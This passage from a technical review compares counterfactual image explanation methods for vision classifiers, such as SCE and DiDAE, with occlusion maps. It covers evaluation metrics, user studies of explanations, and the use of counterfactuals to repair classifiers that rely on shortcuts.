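non-adversarial rate = edits that change both networks' labels / edits that change the original classifier's label.

An edit that exploits a peculiarity of one network's weights probably won't affect the copy. The table shows results for a blond-hair classifier and for a smile classifier trained on photographs in which a copyright tag was correlated with smiling.

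| Method | Blond hair | Smile with copyright tag |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 80.4% | 55.9% |
| DiME | 64.1% | 12.4% |
| FastDiME | 52.3% | 14.8% |
| SCE | 97.8% | 100% |

Without the copyright tag, ACE did better than SCE on smiles (98.0% against 92.6%). The comparison may also favour SCE, because a trained copy of the classifier guides SCE's search and another copy evaluates the result.

The rate leaves out failed attempts. If a method changes the labels of only 10 images out of 1,000 and 9 of those edits also work on the copy, it scores 90%. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues therefore also reported a non-adversarial flip rate, which divides by all the images and would give the same method 0.9%.

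The researchers acknowledge that both rates can miss a meaningless edit if it works on several networks trained on the same data. This seems to have happened with SCE, their own earlier method, which scored 96.5% on both rates for a blond-hair classifier. In a random sample of 16 faces, many of its edits were masks and textures that looked nothing like a real face. They therefore give more weight to whether the pictures help to repair the classifier.

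In a simpler test, Chowdhury and colleagues blur each counterfactual and run the classifier again. Blurring should destroy an invisible pattern but leave a visible change intact. For handwritten digits, blurring lowered C3LT's success rate from 100% to 79%, but Mirror-CFE's only from 100% to 99%.

On microscope images of blood cells, however, the test missed obvious cases. PGD, a standard adversarial attack, still succeeded on 99% of these images after blurring. Mirror-CFE's first counterfactuals just past the boundary also scored 99%, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe the one they show as adversarial. That example began to look more like the target class only as the edit moved further from the boundary, which made it a less minimal counterfactual.

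Good scores for closeness and realism can also be misleading. REVISE and CEM had the best such scores on digits but reached the target label for only 2% and 3% of images. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect adversarial edits, but edits too small to have any effect would also explain these results.

### One picture shows one route

Bender and colleagues describe a classifier that changes its label from "blond" to "not blond" when an edit darkens the hair or adds a beard. A viewer who saw only the picture with darker hair would probably conclude that the classifier works properly. The bearded picture shows that it also uses signs of a person's sex. An incomplete explanation is especially misleading here because the expected change gives the viewer no sign of this shortcut.

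According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a set of counterfactuals should together reveal all the relevant features, and each image should ideally change only one concept and lie just past the decision boundary. The study also notes that the requirements for a good counterfactual can contradict one another.

Many methods rely on random noise to produce different answers, but SCE blocks the changes it has already used. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie. The second search then has to keep the bow tie and change something else, such as the hat. Bender and colleagues measured diversity as

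1 − cosine similarity of the two changes,

where each change is a list of differences in 40 facial attributes. The result is zero if both counterfactuals change the attributes in the same proportions. For blond hair, SCE averaged 0.76 and the other three methods between 0.39 and 0.52.

In practice, SCE found only one or two distinct counterfactuals per photograph. For one smiling face, one edit covered the smile with heavy make-up and the other outlined the face in black. Failing to find a third counterfactual doesn't prove that there is none. The method also blocks changes partly by their location, and the 2026 paper notes that this fails when two features overlap, for example when one affects the whole image.

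The 2026 paper's method, DiDAE, can separate overlapping features. It uses a general-purpose image model such as CLIP and describes the model's internal representation with a dictionary of directions. In some dictionaries, the directions are fitted to named properties, such as blond hair. DiDAE moves the image's representation along one direction at a time, to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images, and a diffusion model draws the result. On a classifier of blond hair, its two counterfactuals for each face had a diversity of 0.72, compared with 0.23 for SCE. However, the model used to measure diversity was trained on the same attribute labels as DiDAE's dictionary, which the researchers acknowledge favours their method. DiDAE also won't show a property separately if the dictionary has no direction for it.

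A complete set of counterfactuals can be large. Suppose ten properties matter. Showing every possibility takes ten pictures if changing any one property changes the label, and 45 if any two must change together. An attribution method can instead give a single number for each property, which is the advantage Covert and colleagues see in removal. They describe the choice as a trade-off between simplicity and completeness, because one counterfactual is easy to understand but shows little about how much the model depends on each feature.

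A summary with one number per feature can't show whether either of two features is enough or both are needed, as with the Shapley values of the ladder and the lettering. Removing features also covers fewer changes than the counterfactual images do, because it rarely adds anything, such as a beard. The ten numbers are more concise than the pictures, but they may not summarise the same changes.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) derives importance scores from a set of counterfactuals and compares them with those of attribution methods. It argues that counterfactuals focus on whether a feature is necessary for the output, while most attribution methods focus on whether it is sufficient. Occlusion is closer to counterfactuals in this respect, because it removes one region and leaves the rest of the image intact. A simple score would be the share of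 counterfactuals in which a property changes, but it would depend on how the search chose its examples. If a search produced nine pictures with darker hair and one with a beard, this wouldn't show that hair mattered nine times as much as the beard.

### Several changes and no measure of each

An entangled edit changes several properties at once. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues trained a blond-hair classifier on photographs in which hair colour and sex were linked in 98% of cases. A diffusion autoencoder, which edits every image in a single direction across the classifier's boundary, changed hair colour, make-up and sex together.

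DiDAE changed only one of these properties at a time, but the label often stayed the same. Its non-adversarial flip rate was 58.9%, compared with 96.5% for SCE. Bender and colleagues explain that if the hair becomes darker but the face remains female, the two cues conflict and the label is close to random.

Requiring the label to change causes part of this problem. Suppose the score for "blond" is 0.1, plus 0.4 for light hair and 0.4 for a female face, and the label changes below 0.5. A blonde woman scores 0.9. Changing either property alone lowers the score to 0.5, which leaves the label unchanged. Changing both lowers it to 0.1, so a search for a counterfactual has to return the entangled edit. Someone who instead recorded the score after each change would learn that each property contributes 0.4.

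Separating the properties also depends on the generator. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a generator trained on observed images isn't guaranteed to isolate concepts as intended. For example, if someone changes another attribute of a young person's face and leaves "young" switched on, the face is expected to stay equally young, but it may not.

Researchers can measure how much each part of an edit contributes when the parts are separable. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) computes an attribution map from an image and its counterfactual, then tests the map by copying the highlighted features from one to the other. Because the replacement comes from the counterfactual, the test doesn't need a blank patch.

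In an invented example, a counterfactual turns the red fire engine into a white vehicle without a ladder. An investigator can use the same idea to separate the two changes by also making the partly edited pictures, one of a white vehicle with a ladder and one of a red vehicle without one.

| Picture | "Fire engine" score |
|---|---|
| Red, with ladder (original) | 0.92 |
| White, with ladder | 0.85 |
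| Red, without ladder | 0.50 |
| White, without ladder (counterfactual) | 0.20 |

Changing the paint alone lowers the score by 0.07, and removing the ladder alone lowers it by 0.42. Together they lower it by 0.72, so 0.23 comes from the combination. Shapley values split that 0.23 equally between the two changes, which gives 0.185 for the paint and 0.535 for the ladder. The counterfactual image by itself would have shown none of these numbers, and a viewer might well have thought the striking new colour mattered most.

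To test the ladder, the investigator can copy only that region from one picture to the other. If an edit changes both the colour and the outline of the cab, however, copying the cab transfers both changes, and the measurement, like occlusion, cannot separate their effects. The investigator then needs a generator that can change each property separately.

### Computing cost compared with occlusion

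The occlusion map with 625 positions takes 626 runs of the classifier, including one for the original image, and measures the effect of covering each position. A single DiME attempt takes 1,830 denoising steps and produces one picture, with no separate measurement for each of its parts.

He and Gori timed several methods on brain scans 256 pixels wide. DiME took 294 seconds per image, ACE 21 seconds, FastDiME 16 seconds, and their own method 0.25 seconds. SCE sends gradients through its diffusion model at every step, and in the 2026 comparison it produced about 0.02 counterfactuals per second, or one every 50 seconds. DiDAE doesn't use gradients during the edit and produced 14.3 per second for faces and 47.8 for the pictures of squares, but only 0.35 for microscope images of tissue.

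These figures exclude preparation. The diffusion methods in the 2026 comparison need a generator trained on the relevant kind of image, and SCE also needs its surrogate. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) avoids training a new generator by applying SCE's ideas to a large pretrained one. This saves time and allows higher resolutions, but the generator then brings in tendencies learned from data that may have little to do with the classifier's training data. Kelly and colleagues need no generator, but they have to run ReX on every reference image beforehand.

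Once an investigator can make the changes separately, measuring their contributions takes little computation. Five separable changes have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so even exact Shapley values need only 32 runs of the classifier, about a twentieth of the number needed for the occlusion map.

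## What people learn from each kind of explanation

An explanation can be faithful to a classifier and still leave people with a false idea of it. Researchers check for this by showing people explanations and then testing whether they can, for example, name the properties the classifier uses, predict its output for a new image, or recognise the objects themselves. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, a pair of photographs may teach someone to tell two kinds of bird apart without revealing much about the classifier.

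### Synthetic animals with known biases

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could discover which properties a network relies on. They made Two4Two, a set of synthetic images of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs usually sits further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy.

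Leg position was a number from 0 to 1. Peekies had values up to 0.52 and Stretchies had values from 0.48, so leg position didn't determine the class between 0.48 and 0.52. In that range, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so learning colour could help the network classify them. The shape of the blocks, from cubes to spheres, was also linked to the class, but only for animals whose leg position already determined it. Background colour and posture had no link to the class.

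Sixt and colleagues checked which of these biases the network had learned by changing one attribute at a time and recording the network's response, much as one would measure the causal concept effect.

| Attribute changed | Labels that changed | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
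| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

R² is the share of the variation in the score that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains. It is high for colour because making an animal bluer consistently pushes the score towards Peeky. Bending the body moves the score about as far as changing the block shape does, but in no consistent direction. The study therefore counts legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Posture would also be relevant if the definition included any effect on the score.

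### A grid, counterfactual images and highlighted regions

Each participant saw one of three explanations of the same network. The simplest, which served as the baseline, was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by score from "very certain for Peeky" to "very certain for Stretchy". It showed only images and the network's outputs.

Another group saw counterfactual images, arranged in rows in which one animal gradually changed from one class to the other. No separate generator was necessary, because the network is invertible. It turns an image x into a list of numbers z = φ(x), computes the score w·z + b, and can turn any such list back into an image. The counterfactual is

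φ⁻¹(z + αw),

and the step α changes the score by exactly α × (w·w).

The remaining group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from one of the network's middle layers. Each concept had example pictures with the matching regions highlighted. The researchers chose the five of ten concepts that correlated best with the score, but even these had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34.

Participants had academic degrees, watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network and earned a bonus for every correct answer. In a preliminary study with the grid alone, 86% of participants recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did, which left room for a better explanation. Of the 240 people who finished the main study, the researchers excluded 48 whose written answers showed copying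 or a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | People | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid sorted by score | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Highlighted concept regions | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

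Overall, counterfactual images were not significantly better than the grid (p = 0.44). They helped people recognise that the legs and colour mattered, but made them worse at dismissing the background. These three differences were statistically significant, but the results for single attributes are weaker evidence because Sixt and colleagues had preregistered only the overall comparisons.

The written answers suggest why colour was hard to find in the grid. Many people expected a relevant property to separate the classes perfectly, and dismissed colour once they saw blue animals in both classes. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. A row of counterfactual images partly avoids this problem, because the same animal changes colour as its score changes.

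### Faint changes in the background

The counterfactual images also changed the background slightly. Of the people who saw them, 29 wrote that the background stayed the same. Another 21 noticed a change, and 12 of them concluded that the network used it, and 9 thought it was too small to matter.

Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to read each attribute from a picture, and used it to measure the changes. Along a row, the legs' position changed by 0.662 on average, block shape by 0.624, animal colour by 0.440 and background colour by 0.045. The background colour changed about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, but even that small change misled some people.

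The network produced the images itself, so a separate generator can't have caused this. The rows didn't show how large an effect each change had, so participants had to judge each change's importance by how visible it was. With a measured effect for each attribute, such as the R² values the researchers had already computed, participants would have known that they could ignore the background.

### What the highlighted regions say about occlusion

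People who saw the highlighted regions scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Four out of five called the background relevant. Some expected the highlights to cover only the legs if the legs mattered, but the highlights usually covered the whole animal. One participant reasoned that if the animal was highlighted and the background wasn't, "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". The red ball presents the same ambiguity because its colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

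Sixt and colleagues didn't test an occlusion map, so their result is only indirect evidence about occlusion. Their highlighted regions showed where a concept was active inside the network, whereas an occlusion map shows how covering each part of the picture changes the score. The concepts were also only weakly related to the score, so they might have been poor explanations even with perfect highlighting. An occlusion map of these animals would probably also have left people to guess between colour and shape, but it might have shown more clearly that the background mattered little.

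### Teaching people to recognise birds

In an earlier experiment, Goyal and colleagues tested whether their explanations, made by copying regions from one bird photograph into another, could teach people to recognise species. The participants were 26 graduate students of machine learning. Each session covered two species, with nine training photographs and five test photographs, and participants completed about six sessions on average.

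During training, a student who chose the wrong species received one of three kinds of feedback: a plain notice of the error, a Grad-CAM map of the region that mattered most for the predicted species, or a counterfactual pair of matching regions from photographs of the two species. In the test, students identified birds without example photographs or feedback. They were right 71.1% of the time after plain notices, 74.3% after Grad-CAM maps and 78.8% after counterfactual pairs.

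The counterfactual pairs' advantage over plain notices was significant only at the 87% confidence level, and their advantage over Grad-CAM only at the 51% level. Researchers usually require 95%. If the pairs and Grad-CAM worked equally well, a difference this large would still arise by chance about half the time. Nine other people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 61.7% without explanations and 72.4% with the counterfactual pairs, but that group was even smaller and was not tested with Grad-CAM.

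Even a clear result would have shown only that the pairs help people learn about birds. If the network had relied on the water behind a seabird, a faithful explanation would have highlighted the water, and the students would have learned a bad rule.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger experiment, in which 1,150 people drew common objects for a program to recognise. When the program was wrong, it showed them drawings from the intended class or similar drawings from other classes. Only the drawings from the intended class improved people's understanding of the program. This result may not carry over to counterfactual images, because the contrasting drawings were existing ones, sometimes from several other classes at once, and not edited versions of the person's own drawing.

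### Predicting a network's output from a map

Two studies of attribution maps tested whether people could predict what a network would do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples in which the network had succeeded or failed. Half of the participants also saw an attribution map of each example, made by layer-wise relevance propagation.

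The maps raised the share of correct predictions from 55.1% to 60.7%, or by less than one photograph out of 14. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Showing the network's scores made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores affected people's confidence. Participants predicted the network's successes fairly well, but were wrong more often than right about its errors. They expected it to be correct for 67% of the chosen photographs, but it was correct for only 43%.

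Maps of objects that the network had missed were especially unhelpful, because they usually highlighted very little. The maps also strongly influenced which features people mentioned. When people saw maps, 84% of the features they mentioned were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without maps.

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) used tasks closer to a developer's work. Its 42 participants had some experience of machine learning. In the first task, they chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. One network had learned to detect buses and trains, while the other had learned from mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks. In the second task, they predicted whether blurring a rectangle covering 36% of a photograph would change a network's label, which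 amounts to predicting the result of an occlusion experiment.

Some participants received no maps, and others received SmoothGrad maps, Grad-CAM maps or artificial "oracle" maps, which followed simple rules and were meant to hint strongly at the answer. They saw the maps either with the training examples only or with both the training examples and the test questions. Without maps, people were right 67.8% of the time on the first task and 56.9% on the second. With maps, the averages ranged from 48.9% to 80.0% on the first task and from 54.2% to 68.1% on the second. None of the 12 differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, even for the oracle maps.

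With about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one in 2020. The failure of the oracle maps is still worrying, because they were meant to show the most a map could help. People interpreted them in widely different ways, even though the maps followed simple rules.

Maps may also distract people from simple patterns. When the network had detected no bus or train, blurring never changed its answer. Among participants without maps, 83% noted this, compared with only 13% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps.

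Neither study tested occlusion maps. The students given structured attention graphs predicted the effect of covering part of a photograph much better, but those graphs showed the scores of many covered versions, which is much closer to what the students had to predict.

### How people make counterfactual images

Delaney and colleagues also investigated whether people make the kind of small edit that most methods look for. They gave 42 computer science students a simple drawing tool and 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified. Knowing both the wrong label and the right one, the students added or erased pixels to help the network label each digit correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. Another five people edited 30 misclassified sketches of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

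The researchers compared these edits with the output of four methods. Min-Edit looks for the closest input with another label, as Wachter and colleagues proposed. CEM and VLK add conditions that keep the image close to the data, and Revise searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

On the digits, people changed the images significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK did. This was true even of the students who had tried to make the smallest changes. Revise's edits were about as large as people's when measured by straight-line distance, and larger when measured by the sum of absolute changes. When a model had misclassified a sketch of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, whereas the programs changed a few pixels almost invisibly or produced no answer.

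The network's predictions were also more certain for the human edits. Delaney and colleagues ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaged its probability for the target label. The average was 0.94 for digits edited by people and 0.66 for those edited by VLK, the best of the four methods.

For each image, the comparison used the average of everyone's edits. This can't have exaggerated the size of the human edits, because the average of several pictures is never further from the original than those pictures are on average. But it may have made the edited images look more typical of the target class, since averaging removes individual quirks.

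The human edits, which Delaney and colleagues treat as a "ground truth" for explanations, are better evidence of what people consider a natural correction than of what the network responds to. The students couldn't see the network's scores while drawing, so they showed what a proper 5 looks like. If the network had relied on a stray dot in the corner, the faithful counterfactual would have changed the dot, but probably no student would have made that change.

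### Ratings and automatic measures

Since user studies are expensive, researchers usually compare counterfactual methods by automatic measures such as closeness and realism. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures match people's opinions. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations, with about 24 people rating each one. They judged whether an explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the predicted class seemed accurate.

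The explanations were of tabular data, not images. One dataset described mushrooms, another described people's eating habits and weight, and another described patients with possible heart disease. The seven automatic measures included the number of features changed, the distance from the original and from the training data, and whether a second classifier agreed with the new label. Image researchers use similar versions of all of these measures.

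Of the seven measures, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating across all 85 explanations. It compares how close the altered example is to its new class with how close it is to the other classes. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

Explanations that changed more varied features tended to get lower ratings in the mushroom dataset but higher ones in the weight dataset. Liedeker and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 combinations of the seven measures. Linear models did worse than guessing the average rating every time, and using more than three or four measures generally made the predictions worse.

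With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships, and its results apply to images only by analogy. Low agreement also doesn't show that the measures are wrong, because ratings reflect satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. The participants' answers in Two4Two are better evidence of understanding than ratings because they could be checked against the network's measured behaviour.

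### Using counterfactual images to repair a classifier

A developer who finds a shortcut usually wants to remove it. The accuracy of the repaired classifier then gives a test of the explanations that doesn't depend on opinions. Bender and colleagues, whose SCE algorithm searches for several distinct counterfactuals, used a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation:

1. Make a counterfactual image for each training image.
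2. Have a teacher judge whether the edit changed the property that ought to determine the label.
3. If it didn't, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged collection.

An edit might make a copyright tag more visible on a photograph of an unsmiling face and cause the classifier to change its label to "smiling". The mouth hasn't changed, so the edited photograph is added to the training data with the label "not smiling". These "false" counterfactuals are the images that help repair the classifier.

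The teacher in these experiments was a program that knew the right answers, so the results show whether the images contained useful information, but not whether a person would have noticed it.

Bender and colleagues report each result as a gain, the share of the classifier's errors that the repair removed:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

For example, a repair that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% has a gain of 50%. Accuracy is measured on test images without the artificial link between the shortcut and the label. The table gives the gains for three shortcuts, all in the same type of network.

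| Shortcut | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on smiling faces | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Background brightness in pictures of squares | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Hospital in microscope images of tissue | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

DiME changed the label for 93% of the tissue images, yet the repair left the classifier slightly worse. A high flip rate is evidently weak evidence that the images are useful. On the pictures of squares, SCE still gained 89.9% when the researchers replaced its mechanism for finding different counterfactuals with random variation. Without the diffusion model that keeps the edits realistic, the gain was only 32.8%.

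### Accuracy before and after repair

In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (January 2026), Bender and Morik applied the same procedure to images from DiDAE, which edits a picture along separate directions in a general-purpose model's representation. They trained classifiers on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time. One task again used the pictures of squares, with the background as the shortcut. In the other, the label was blond hair and the shortcut was the person's sex.

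The test images contained every combination of label and shortcut equally often, so a classifier that used only the shortcut would be right half the time. The next table compares the repaired classifiers with those from other methods. GroupDRO and DFR are designed to improve accuracy on rare combinations, such as blond men. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use attribution maps to reduce reliance on irrelevant features.

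| Repair method | Accuracy, squares | Accuracy, blond hair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 74.3% |
| DFR | 52.1% | 77.5% |
| GroupDRO | 61.3% | 73.0% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 74.4% |
| Counterfactual images from DiDAE | 91.9% | 78.3% |

The squares classifier had relied almost entirely on the background, and the counterfactual images largely corrected this. In the blond hair task, they raised accuracy by only four percentage points, less than one point more than DFR did. SCE did slightly better than DiDAE in both tasks, with gains of 88.8% and 23.4%, but it was far slower.

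The same table of gains casts more doubt on automatic measures. For blond hair, 92% of SCE's edits changed the label in a way that also worked on a second network, compared with 42% for DiDAE. Yet DiDAE's gain was 20.4%, only three points lower. (The accuracies in the table above imply a gain of about 16% for DiDAE, so the paper's own figures don't quite agree.)

Bender and Morik also repaired simple classifiers that take their input from a large pretrained model, which stays unchanged. With CLIP as the pretrained model, accuracy on faces rose from 55.0% to 72.3%. On squares, it rose from 73.4% to 92.4%, but there the "foundation model" was a network they had trained to output the square's position and brightness and the background's brightness. This made the properties unusually easy to separate.

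For comparison, they deleted the shortcut's direction from the pretrained model's representation, a form of concept removal. Accuracy reached 66.8% for faces and 87.6% for squares, a smaller improvement than the counterfactual images gave. They suggest that this is because a large model stores the same information in several directions, and editing the picture changes all of them while deletion removes only one.

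With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals for each direction, a human teacher who judged every image would make 5,000 decisions. Bender and Morik propose judging each direction once, as a group, which would take 10 decisions. This works only if all the edits along a direction change the same property.

### Would occlusion have found the same shortcuts?

Bender and colleagues didn't include occlusion in these comparisons, but the nature of each shortcut suggests how well it would have done.

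The copyright tag is the easiest case because it always appears in the bottom right corner. Covering it on a tagged photograph should lower the "smiling" score, and a developer would see the corner highlighted on the map, as the watermark was on the maps of horse pictures. The covered images could even be used for the repair, since covering the tag doesn't change whether the face is smiling. But if either the tag or the smile is enough for the classifier to predict "smiling", covering one at a time has no effect. Occlusion also can't test the tag's effect on a photograph without one, whereas a counterfactual image can add it.

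A small grey square covers little of the background, so the drops in the model's score might be small and spread over the picture. Covering the whole background at once would be more informative, if the grey differs enough from the original brightness. In these pictures, brightness is the background's only property, so finding that the model relies on the background would be enough to identify the shortcut. In an ordinary photograph, the background could matter for its colour, its texture or the objects in it.

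Tissue images from different hospitals often differ in their staining, which affects the colour of the whole image. If a classifier relies on the stain, its occlusion map might be almost uniform, as in the example of a classifier that uses average brightness. Changing the stain colour would be a better test, but somebody has to suspect the stain first. Counterfactual images didn't solve the problem either, since even SCE removed only 22% of the errors here.

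If covering the face caused a large drop in a classifier's score for blond hair, that would be a useful warning, because the face shouldn't affect how it classifies hair colour. But the occlusion map wouldn't show whether the classifier was responding to make-up, a beard or the shape of the jaw. A counterfactual image that changed the score by adding a beard, while leaving the hair alone, would show that the classifier was responding to the beard.

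The results for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC fit this pattern. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 27 points on the squares, where the shortcut occupies its own area of the image, and by at most 0.2 points on blond hair. However, neither is an occlusion method, and a developer might find a shortcut with a map and still fail to remove it.
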